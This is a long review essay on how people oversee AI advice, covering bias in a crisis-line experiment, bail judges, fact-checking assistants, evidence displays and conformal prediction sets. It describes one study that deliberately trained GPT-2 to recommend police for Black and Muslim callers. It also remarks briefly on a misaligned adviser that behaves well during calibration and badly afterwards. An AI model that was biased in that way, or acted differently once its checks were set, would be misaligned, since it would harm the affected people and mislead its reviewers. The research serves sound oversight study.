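Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer guiding the crews apparently kept working, and a working aid may well help people manage a broken valve. They also doubted the measure of awareness, because it covered how important each reading was but not what the reading currently showed. They pointed out that the operators' own ratings of feeling out of touch with the process did rise with automation, as the lumberjack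 effect predicts. Still, they accepted that few experiments had used real operators and called the question open.

Jamieson and Skraaning remained sceptical in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Endsley (2024) called their criticism unsupported, while *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argued that researchers define "automation failure" either too narrowly or too broadly. The definition matters for advice because, if Wickens and colleagues are right about the valve, the nuclear crews never had to catch a wrong instruction, and their good results do not conflict with the pilots' bad ones.

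### A biased model on a crisis line

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test with a language model. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

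The experimenters randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Since the emergency was otherwise the same, if participants called the police more often for one group, race or religion had to be the reason. The experimenters could identify this effect without knowing the right answer to any call.

The advice came from two versions of GPT-2. Adam and colleagues trained one version to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, which took 2,000 short example sentences. The other version treated the groups alike. Some participants saw the model's output as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw it as a descriptive flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The two versions and two forms of advice made four groups, and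 a fifth group had no AI. Each group had 79 to 114 clinicians or non-experts.

The next table shows how a man's race or religion affected the odds of a police call. The odds ratios for race compare him with a white man, and those for religion compare him with a man whose religion the summary did not mention. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.5 means the odds were 50% higher.

| Participants and caller | No AI | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
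|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.54 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Only the biased recommendations produced statistically significant differences. Clinicians followed the bias about as much as non-experts did. When shown biased flags, both groups decided much as people did without AI. Adam and colleagues conclude that recommendations encourage blind acceptance, while flags let people correct for a model's mistakes.

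The evidence that the two displays had different effects is stronger for religion than for race. For the Muslim callers, the gap between the displays is clear among both clinicians and non-experts. For the African-American callers, a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the gap is too small to show that the displays' effects differed, even though the result was significant under only one of them.

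### Better judgement or less influence

The participants who saw flags may have judged the model's suggestions better, or they may just have paid less attention to all of them. Adam and colleagues report odds ratios for how strongly the model's output affected decisions, which help distinguish these explanations. An odds ratio of 1 means that a suggestion to call the police had no effect on the decision.

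| Participants | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Neither flag had a detectable effect on non-experts. They largely ignored both flags rather than telling good ones from bad. Their decisions stayed fair because they were fair to begin with, so a company could have achieved the same result without the AI.

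Clinicians also gave the unbiased model less weight when it only raised flags. For example, a clinician who would call the police in 30% of cases where the model does not suggest it would call in 54% when the unbiased model recommends it (odds ratio 2.74), but in only 40% when that model raises a flag (odds ratio 1.57). Flags must therefore protect against the biased model partly because they influence clinicians less in general.

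But the clinicians may also have told good advice from bad, because they followed the unbiased flags a little and the biased flags not at all. This is the experiment's best evidence that describing a risk can help people do so, and it is borderline. Based on the published intervals, the odds ratio for the unbiased flags was about 1.8 times that for the biased ones, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 3.3. Adam and colleagues also point out that the biased model suggested the police more often overall, which clinicians may have found unreasonable. A model with the same bias but a normal number of flags might not have made them suspicious.

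The two displays also differed in more than wording, because when the model's output favoured medical help, the recommendation group saw advice to send it but the flag group saw nothing. A recommendation's influence was therefore measured by comparing two opposite instructions, and a flag's by comparing a warning with no message. The difference in influence might have been smaller if the flag group had also seen a message such as "no sign of violence".

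None of the calls in this experiment had a right answer, so nobody can calculate a catch rate or d′ from it. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose reviewers reject 40% of the AI's wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones, and that with flags they go against 70% of its wrong judgements and 30% of its right ones. Then d′ is about 1.0 for both displays, so the flags make reviewers harder to persuade but no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, reviewers with flags catch 30 more errors but also make 180 more false overrides. The flags are then better only if a missed error is more than six times as bad as a false override.

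Few researchers have followed this up in medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review of 45 studies of clinicians, includes only one that compares prescriptive with descriptive advice, apparently the crisis-line experiment. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings, and only three used large language models. So the advantage of flags for clinicians working with a current chatbot is a reasonable guess from older evidence.

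### Judges who already knew the risk

The best field evidence on adding recommendations to risk information comes from Kentucky's courts. They used a much simpler algorithm, a 12-question checklist, to predict whether a defendant awaiting trial would commit a new offence or miss a court date. Judges saw whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, and decided whether to require money bail. In June 2011 a new law kept the same checklist but added a recommendation to set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk.

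*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that in the months before the change, about 90% of cases had a low or moderate score, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of those. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) measures how this changed under the new law. High-risk cases received no recommendation, so Albright could use them to account for other changes at the same time. She also compared cases just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk with those just above it.

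The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimated they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she found that the recommendation by itself raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% for cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors at all. Judges could easily see without a checklist that these defendants were low-risk, so they probably learned nothing new about the case from the recommendation.

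Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, only a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it. The study did not measure whether judges caught errors, and a recommendation backed by a legislature gives more protection from blame than one from an ordinary piece of software. But the same incentive could operate wherever someone reviews an AI's advice. A nurse might suspect that a recommended dose is wrong and still give it, because she alone would have to answer for overriding the system. A clearer display would do little to help, since she already suspects the error. In a trial that counts only rejected recommendations, she would appear to have missed the error, so it is worth also asking reviewers privately what they believed.

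But leaving people freer to disagree doesn't make them good at it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied bail judges who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations. When overriding, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most overrides were no better than random. A new display that merely led these judges to override more often would probably have made their decisions worse.

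### The choices inside a description

A description can also imply a recommendation. Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that even systems that only describe a case can introduce value judgements their users have never endorsed. On the crisis line, the instructions tied calling the police to the risk of violence, so participants had little left to decide if they believed the flag.

The threshold for showing a flag is another such choice. Suppose the designer of the crisis line has a flag appear whenever the model estimates the risk of violence at 20% or more. If the flag is meant to mark calls that need the police, this threshold treats missing a violent patient as four times as bad as sending the police needlessly, because at a 20% risk there are four peaceful patients for every violent one. A dispatcher might think it is twice as bad, or ten times, but she sees only that the call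 is flagged.

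## Showing evidence without a verdict

Unlike a risk flag, an evidence-only display does not reveal what the AI has concluded about a case. The rater checking the Forth Bridge sentence gets the results of the assistant's fast search without first seeing the mistake it made with them. But she has to read the evidence herself, and the AI has still chosen which evidence she sees.

### Sending people the hardest sentences

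Jain and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this idea. The average unaided rater judged 75.1% of all the sentences correctly, below the assistant's 87.7%, so having people rate everything would have made the results worse. Instead, they kept the assistant's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and gave people the other 280 sentences. When unaided raters decided those 280 by majority vote, the combination scored 89.3%, better than people or the assistant alone. This probably overstates the gain slightly, because they chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to score it.

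The 280 sentences are therefore where people have something to add, but also where the assistant's advice is most likely to mislead them. Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether such an assistant could still help.

The researchers split online workers into ten groups. One group worked without the assistant but could search the web. Another saw the assistant's search results. A third saw the evidence-only display, which contained the search results and the quotations the assistant had picked from them. Six groups saw different combinations of the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence figure. The last group saw two complete analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Every display carried a warning that the information could be misleading, and a program had checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results.

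### What the quotations changed

The table gives the share of sentences that raters judged correctly. The approximate figures are worked out from the published totals and regression coefficients.

| Display | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
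| Two opposed analyses | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |

One caption in the paper gives the unaided score as 69.3%, but the text, the appendix and the split between right and wrong all fit 67.3%.

The quotations were the only display to beat no assistance by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.023). This is modest evidence, because nine comparisons have perhaps a one-in-five chance of producing at least one result this strong even if none of the displays has any effect. The quotations' lead over the display with reasoning and a verdict, 73.3% to 69.8%, was not statistically significant.

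Nearly all of the gain came from sentences the assistant had got right, where raters with quotations scored eight points higher than unaided raters. On sentences it had got wrong, raters with quotations scored 64.0% and unaided raters 61.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. So the quotations seem to have preserved people's ability to catch the assistant's errors, but the experiment doesn't show that they improved it. The signal-detection measure d′ rose from about 0.85 to 1.2 because raters disagreed less often with the assistant's correct verdicts, which they could not see, while the rate at which they caught errors hardly changed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by Jain, reports a similar result with another kind of help. People gained by adopting correct AI answers, with no significant gain in catching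 wrong ones.

A non-significant difference does not prove that the quotations are harmless. A rough 95% interval, based on the standard errors that Jain and colleagues published for other displays, runs from about six points worse than unaided to ten points better. A company that is especially concerned about missed errors might not accept a possible six-point loss. Still, the display with reasoning and a verdict lowered performance by about 16 points on the same sentences, a drop far too large to be chance.

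Removing the verdict but keeping the reasoning may not be enough. Raters who saw only the reasoning, or only the verdict, also did somewhat worse than unaided raters when the assistant was wrong. None of these differences was significant, but the largest narrowly missed significance. The reasoning also tends to reveal the verdict. In the paper's sample output, the assistant writes that multiple sources confirm a claim about strawberries and vitamin C, and most readers would infer from this that the verdict is "Accurate".

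Raters who saw search results without selected quotations scored 68.7%, about the same as with no assistance. Picking out the relevant passages may therefore be the useful part of the assistant's work, although the direct comparison between displays with and without selected quotations was not significant.

### Better pay and more practice

Online workers still over-relied on verdicts when they were paid for accuracy as well as by the hour. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled the hour's pay for raters who scored at least 80%. With the bonus, unaided raters scored 67.1% on the sentences the assistant had got wrong, up from 61.4%, but raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters on those sentences. Raters with quotations scored 72.4% overall, against 68.9% for unaided raters with the same bonus. This lead was smaller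 than without the bonus and no longer significant.

Practice made a larger difference. In a later wave, Jain and colleagues opened the work to everyone who had taken part before. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was now 74.1%, up from 67.3%, and quotations no longer helped. The display with quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%, a significant loss. (The same display without the confidence figure made no significant difference.)

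Perhaps these raters had learned to find good sources themselves, so the assistant's search saved them little effort. The more motivated and capable workers may also have been more likely to return, and some had probably used the assistant in an earlier session. Whatever the reason, a display that helps newcomers may be useless a few months later, and one that seems unhelpful in a first trial may be harmful by then.

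### Passages against explanations in 2023

An earlier experiment found that explanations from a language model are quick to read but mislead people when they are wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 online workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check against Wikipedia. Some workers saw only the claim. Others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, or a short explanation by GPT-3.5 that said whether the claim was true. The model had the same ten paragraphs and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

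Accuracy was 59% with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. When the model was right, workers with explanations scored 87% and workers with paragraphs 79%. When it was wrong, workers with explanations scored only 35%, compared with 54% for workers with paragraphs and 49% for workers who saw only the claim. Many of those misled said the explanation looked convincing, especially where it quoted the paragraphs.

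Workers who saw both the paragraphs and the explanation scored 87% when the model was right but only 43% when it was wrong, so showing both did not combine the strengths of the two. The sample was small, with 16 people in each group and four or five wrong explanations per person, but the result is a reason to be wary of the common design that puts an AI summary above its sources.

The model is now old, and a current one would make fewer mistakes on these claims, but people would not necessarily be better at noticing the mistakes that remain.

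### Newer tests with passages

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast with a newer model. 162 people checked facts that an AI had extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the AI's answers were errors planted for the experiment. To check each answer, people had either the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or a language model's explanation. They saw the AI's answer every time, so the experiment tests the effect of leaving out a second opinion on the answer, not of hiding the answer.

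The published accuracy and acceptance figures allow an estimate of the catch rate for each display:

| What people had | Catch rate | False override rate | d′ | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 33 |
| Explanation | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 25 |

People with explanations missed well over half of the errors. But d′ is almost the same in all three rows, which suggests that the displays mostly changed how willing people were to accept an answer. With paragraphs, people demanded more proof and rejected more good answers as well as more bad ones. That is still worthwhile if missed errors do serious harm.

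Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify whatever answer it was given, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer. This gave the explanations an unfair advantage in persuading people. An explanation written to test the answer might have done less harm.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed a more ambitious way to show evidence, which he calls evaluative AI. The person chooses which hypothesis to consider, and the system gives evidence for and against it instead of recommending an answer.

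*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this with 302 people, who judged whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price. The AI treated features such as the age of the house as evidence for or against each price band. When people saw its prediction and the evidence for it, they agreed with 74% of its wrong predictions. When they saw the evidence for all three bands and no prediction, they agreed with 53%. The share of right predictions they disagreed with rose less, from 18% to 24%. Here d′ did improve, from about 0.3 to 0.6, so this is some of the better evidence that hiding a verdict can help people discriminate. However, the study had no unaided group, and the AI was wrong on half of the houses.

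A third group saw the evidence behind the AI's prediction but not which price band the evidence was about. They went against 41% of the AI's correct predictions, apparently because they could not tell what the evidence was meant to support and relied on their own views about houses.

### Two opposed cases

If a single argument misleads people, a designer could show an argument for each side, hoping that the case for the wrong answer will look weak next to the case for the right one. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters shown both arguments scored 64.9% overall, the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly below unaided raters. The arguments didn't help them when the assistant was right, and didn't clearly hurt them when it was wrong. Raters may have ignored the display, which contained twice as much text as the next longest. The study was also a weak test of the idea, because the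 assistant had never been trained to argue for both sides.

Si and colleagues had more success, but only when their model's ordinary explanation was wrong. In those cases, workers who instead saw a case for and a case against scored 56%, compared with 35% with the ordinary explanation. When the ordinary explanation was right, they scored 73%, compared with 87%. Neither result was significantly better than showing the Wikipedia paragraphs.

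The false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins shows the difficulty. The argument for the claim repeated that he ranked third, while the argument against it gave his rank as fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, and workers who could see neither the article nor any quotation from it could judge by little except which argument sounded better. The reason they wrote down most often for their decisions was the relative strength of the two arguments.

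### How accurate the AI must be before a verdict helps

Like Skitka's aid, a display with a verdict has a break-even point, the AI accuracy at which it does as well as evidence alone. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters with quotations alone score 79.3*a* + 64.0(1 − *a*), and raters with quotations, reasoning and a verdict score 86*a* + 45(1 − *a*). The scores are equal when 6.7*a* = 19(1 − *a*), or when *a* is about 74%. The assistant was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, well below the break-even point.

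The other experiments had similar results. Each pair of figures in the table shows how well people did when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Experiment | AI accuracy in the test | Evidence | Verdict or explanation | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 60.5% | 79% / 64% | 86% / 45% | 74% |
| Si and colleagues | 78% | 79% / 54% | 87% / 35% | 70% |
| Irons and colleagues | 70% | 84% / 81% | 98% / 40% | 74% |
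| Le and colleagues | 50% | 76% / 47% | 82% / 26% | 76% |

In the figures for Le and colleagues, any rejection of a wrong prediction counts as a success, even if the person then chose another wrong price. The four results may be close partly by luck, but in each case a wrong verdict hurt people's performance two to three times as much as a right one helped.

Many AI systems are right far more than three times in four, so it might seem that most products should show the verdict. There are two problems with that conclusion. In Jain and colleagues' figures, the AI alone beats people with either display once it is more than about 76% accurate. The verdict display is then the most accurate choice only between 74% and 76%, and slightly different rounding makes even that range disappear. Above it, a company that wanted only accuracy would do without the rater. (People in the experiment by Irons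 and colleagues could check answers much more reliably, and there the verdict display stays ahead of the AI alone until the AI reaches about 95%.)

The break-even point also rises if a missed error is worse than a false override. If it is *k* times as bad, showing the verdict is better only when right verdicts outnumber wrong ones by more than about 2.8*k* to 1. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, or 19 times for every error, showing evidence alone is better once a missed error is about seven times as bad as a false override.

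The other problem is that the calculation holds people's scores fixed while the AI's accuracy changes. Jain and colleagues measured those scores on the sentences where the assistant was least sure. Unaided people also do better on easier sentences, so any display has less room to help. Raters who see verdicts that are nearly always right may stop checking them, so the 45% could fall. The 64% for quotations could fall too, because when the assistant is confidently wrong, it has probably found sources that seem to support its answer. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays beat the quotations at higher levels of confidence, which fits the direction of the calculation. But nobody has measured where the crossover lies for an AI that is right 95% of the time.

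### Whether people read the evidence

Evidence can help only the people who look at it. Irons and colleagues excluded answers from people who had not opened the supporting material, so their results cover only those who had. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), the system showed evidence for and against each option only on request. People made little use of it, and their decisions did not improve significantly.

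Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report much more reading in *Show me the evidence*. They had 208 people judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The verdict was always visible, with or without an explanation, and participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same page. For every claim, 64% of participants opened both documents, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people clicked links to evidence on other websites only 10% to 28% of the time. Keeping the evidence on the same page probably accounts for some of the difference, though participants also had five minutes per claim and little else to do.

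Even so, they accepted 35.7% of the wrong verdicts and rejected 26.6% of the right ones. Explanations made no significant difference to either figure. Explanations had misled people in earlier work, and Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence prevented this here. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without it. Rejecting a verdict was also unusually easy, because people only had to choose "do more research" and did not then have to do any.

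Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. Some readers evidently decide they have seen enough once they have an explanation. This gives designers a reason not to show the AI's explanation at first, whatever its content.

### Time and badly chosen evidence

Evidence takes longer to use than a verdict. Si and colleagues' workers spent 2.5 minutes on each claim when given Wikipedia paragraphs and one minute when given an explanation, a difference of about two and a half hours over 100 claims. If 22 of the 100 explanations were wrong, workers reading paragraphs would catch about four more errors than those reading explanations, which is around 36 extra minutes per error. They would also misjudge about six more of the claims the model had judged correctly. Shorter evidence takes much less time to read. In the experiment by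 Irons and colleagues, which used three short paragraphs instead of ten long ones, each judgement took eight seconds longer than with an explanation.

Every assisted group in Jain and colleagues' experiment took longer than the unaided group, although the assistant had already done the searching. Raters who saw only search results took the longest and gained nothing. Showing fewer passages saves time but increases the chance of leaving out an important one.

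Si and colleagues could measure that risk because they knew which sentences in Wikipedia settled each claim. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked at least one of those sentences. The model's accuracy was 68% on these claims and 80% on the rest, and people who had the paragraphs also did much worse on these claims. One worker, checking the false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times, found mention of a couple of tours but not of eleven, and judged the claim true. Missing evidence can also lead people to reject correct answers. Irons and colleagues suspect this happened in their study when three paragraphs were not enough to confirm an answer. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, people who had the whole text were the most accurate, although their lead over people who had paragraphs was not significant.

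In these cases the person and the AI are working from the same incomplete material, so hiding the verdict gives little protection. It helps most when the AI finds the right sources but misreads them, as with the Forth Bridge. Jain and colleagues sorted their sentences by whether the final verdict was right, and did not check whether the quotations were sound. Their 64.0% is therefore an average over failures of searching and failures of reading, and a system that fails mainly at searching could do worse. Le and colleagues included one house whose evidence pointed clearly to a medium price, although the true price was high. In a smaller follow-up, everyone who saw the evidence for all three price bands chose medium.

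A designer can at least make bad selection easier to notice. A real product should name each source and link each quotation to the surrounding text, so that a reviewer who doubts it can read on. Warren and colleagues withheld the names of their sources so that people's opinions of particular websites wouldn't affect the results, and participants tried to guess from the writing style which documents to trust. Some treated the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability. Jain and colleagues used a program to check that quotations were genuine. This prevents invented quotations, but the adviser can still leave out the one about 1890, either through a poor search or deliberately.

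## Offering a ranking or a shortlist

A shortlist can keep people from considering an answer by leaving it out. The shortlist for the Forth Bridge sentence was "1. Accurate. 2. Disputed.", and a rater choosing between those two might never consider "Inaccurate". But a shortlist can also help when the top recommendation is wrong, because the right answer may be listed second or third. The length of the list can also serve as a warning. If a system lists one diagnosis for most patients but six for a particular patient, the doctor has a reason to look harder at that case.

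### Fixed and varying lengths

A ranked list orders the candidates, usually from most to least probable. The Australian Passport Office uses one to look for identity fraud. Software compares each applicant's photograph with those on file and returns the closest matches, and an officer checks whether any of them shows the same person. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* reports that officers did very poorly on this task, on average no better than university students.

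A fixed-length list always has the same number of entries, such as the model's three most probable answers, however uncertain the model is. A prediction set has one answer when the model's uncertainty is low and more when it is high. Designers can show either kind with or without a ranking.

Conformal prediction is a popular way to build prediction sets. It lets the designer choose the coverage, which is how often the set should contain the right answer.

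### How conformal prediction works

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes split conformal prediction, a common version of the technique. For example, a hospital might want its disease tool to show sets of possible diagnoses that contain the right one for 90% of patients.

1. The hospital sets aside 99 past patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed and whose records played no part in training the model. These are the calibration cases.
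2. The model gives each patient a probability for every disease. The patient's score is 1 minus the probability of the confirmed diagnosis, so a high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
3. The hospital sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. For *n* cases and a coverage of 1 − α, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or 90.
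4. For a new patient, the tool works out a score for every possible diagnosis and shows those at or below the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 25%.

| Patient | Dengue | Influenza | Cold | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 7% | 3% | Dengue |
| B | 45% | 40% | 15% | Dengue, influenza |

The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The score is at or below the threshold in 90 of those places, so the set has a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model produces a high threshold and long sets.

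### What the 90% leaves open

Coverage is an average over cases like the calibration cases. Suppose 80% of patients have typical symptoms, and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 97.5% of them. If the sets contain it for only 60% of the other patients, average coverage is still 90%. Hullman and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee coverage for each case without assumptions about the data, although some applied papers describe conformal sets as "personalized". With only 99 calibration cases, the true average will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points.

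A shortlist that often omits a rare disease when a patient has it limits even a doctor who always recognizes the right diagnosis on the list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who picks the right answer whenever the shortlist includes it and fails otherwise. Her accuracy on each class therefore equals its coverage, which is how often the shortlist includes the right answer for cases in that class.

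The guarantee no longer holds when the cases change. If the hospital calibrates its tool in winter and a dengue outbreak follows in summer, the model may give the true diagnosis lower probabilities than before. Because the threshold hasn't changed, the sets then omit the right answer more often, and nothing on the screen shows this. Some newer methods reweight the calibration cases or adjust the threshold after misses, but they need information about the change or feedback on the right answers. A misaligned adviser that behaved well on the calibration cases and badly afterwards would also invalidate the guarantee.

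When the advice is free text, someone also has to decide what counts as a right answer. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) examines sets of machine-written X-ray reports, where each set should include at least one acceptable report. Software that compares each report with a reference can penalise a correct finding because the reference left it out, so the study used radiologists' judgements of the image instead. Readers therefore need to know who or what judged the reports before they can interpret a promise of 90% coverage.

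### Varying sets against lists of three

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people benefit from a conformal set, a list of answers that varies in length. Each of 450 online workers did one of three tasks: naming the object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. Workers had either no help, the model's three most probable answers, or a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two lists as closely as they could and left out the model's ranking and probabilities.

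| Task | Model's top answer right | Right answer in list of three | Right answer in varying set | Average length of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

Workers with varying sets were significantly more accurate than workers with lists of three on every task. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1%, compared with 55.4%. Neither group was consistently faster.

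The sets were shorter on average and their length also signalled doubt, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the gain. A follow-up suggests that shortness accounts for at least part of it. When Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient procedure on the emotion task, the average set grew to 2.77 answers and accuracy fell to 56.9%. Workers did about as well as before with sets of any given length, but fewer sets had just one answer. Across the tasks, sets helped most when they had one answer and so looked just like a recommendation.

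Some details of the experiment favoured the sets. Workers saw the right answer after every response, which few real jobs offer, so they could learn how far to trust the display. In the emotion task, the words "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" also appeared above every set, whatever its length. That figure was true only on average, and Cresswell and colleagues warn that the longer sets may contain the right answer less often.

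The workers also added little to the model's accuracy. On emotions and names, workers with sets were less accurate than the model's top answer alone. On objects they were more accurate overall, but for types of object that the model recognised badly, such as batteries and bandages, people tended to do worse with the sets than without help.

### Familiar and distorted images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with a single answer, which Cresswell and colleagues did not do. In the experiment, 599 people each labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 categories. One group saw no predictions. The others saw the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten with their probabilities, or a ranked conformal set with a 95% coverage target and no probabilities. Everyone could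 search the full list of categories.

Four of the 16 images were ordinary, like those the model had learned from. On the easy ones, people with sets did no better than people with the other predictions, and sometimes worse. On the hard ones, people with sets did better when the sets were shorter. When the sets averaged 8 labels, people with sets scored 74.2%, those with the top ten 64.5% and those with the top answer 55.6%, though the margins of error overlapped. When the sets averaged about 51 labels, people with sets scored 52.8%.

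The researchers had distorted the other 12 images with blur, frost or snow. On distorted images that were still easy for the model, people did best with its top answer (89.6%) and worst with a set (79.5%). People did better with sets than with the other predictions on hard distorted images, which the next table divides by set length.

| Display | Sets averaging 30 labels: right answer shown | People correct | Sets averaging 91 labels: right answer shown | People correct |
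|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top answer | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

In the group with the longer sets, people did only as well as they could alone. So sets did better than the other displays on unfamiliar images partly because they avoided the harm those displays caused.

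The distortions had voided the guarantee, but the model's confidence happened to fall with its accuracy, so the sets grew and usually still included the right answer. If the model had stayed confident when it was wrong, it could have produced short sets without the right answer. Each column is also based on only ten images.

### When the right answer is missing

A list without the right answer can apparently do more harm than a single wrong suggestion. On the images with the longer sets, the top ten predictions lacked the right answer four times in five, and people who saw them scored 22 points lower than people who saw no predictions. The top prediction alone was wrong nine times in ten on the same images, but people who saw only that prediction scored just 11 points lower.

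One possible reason is that going through ten wrong candidates keeps people too busy to look further. About 60% of those who saw a single answer reported using the category tree to find a better match, compared with about 23% of those who saw ten. Zhang and colleagues suspect over-reliance but call the reasons ambiguous.

An earlier experiment with doctors weakly supports the same conclusion. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021), Harada, Katsukura and colleagues gave 22 physicians 16 case histories and two minutes for each. The physicians could write down up to three diagnoses per case, and a response counted as correct if any of them was right. Half the physicians also saw a list of ten diagnoses from an AI for each case. In eight of the cases, the list did not include the correct diagnosis.

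When the AI's list contained the right diagnosis, physicians who saw it were correct 84.1% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who didn't see it. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the figures were 30.7% and 38.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and overall accuracy was almost the same with and without the list. The physicians could give three answers, so they could add a suggestion from the AI and still keep their own best idea, which a doctor who has to choose one treatment can't do.

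The AI's list of possible diagnoses did change what physicians wrote. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), a further analysis of the same experiment, found that when every entry on the list was wrong, 56% of the diagnoses from physicians who had the list still matched an entry. That was about 15 percentage points more than among physicians who had not seen it. Interns gave nothing but wrong diagnoses from the list in 25% of their cases, compared with 9.4% for senior physicians.

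A list with high coverage can still fail often when the model's top answer is wrong, because in most covered cases the top answer was already right. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), on AI models for cancer, reports a more useful figure called the rescue rate, which is the share of cases with a wrong top answer in which the list still contains the right one. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, the lists of three objects had 95.0% coverage and the model's top answer was right 83.3% of the time, so the rescue rate works out at (95.0 − 83.3) / (100 − 83.3), or 70%. The lists therefore lacked the right answer in three out of ten cases where the model's top answer was wrong.

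### Two answers, or a question in pieces

In a May 2026 follow-up to Jain and colleagues' work, Xu and colleagues showed online workers the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each with a brief explanation. The questions ranged from reading comprehension and graduate-level science to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. They gave workers this help only when the model had little confidence.

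They also tried dividing the work differently. The model split each question into subtasks, about nine on average, and answered them. The worker had to answer the subtasks where the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined everything into a final answer.

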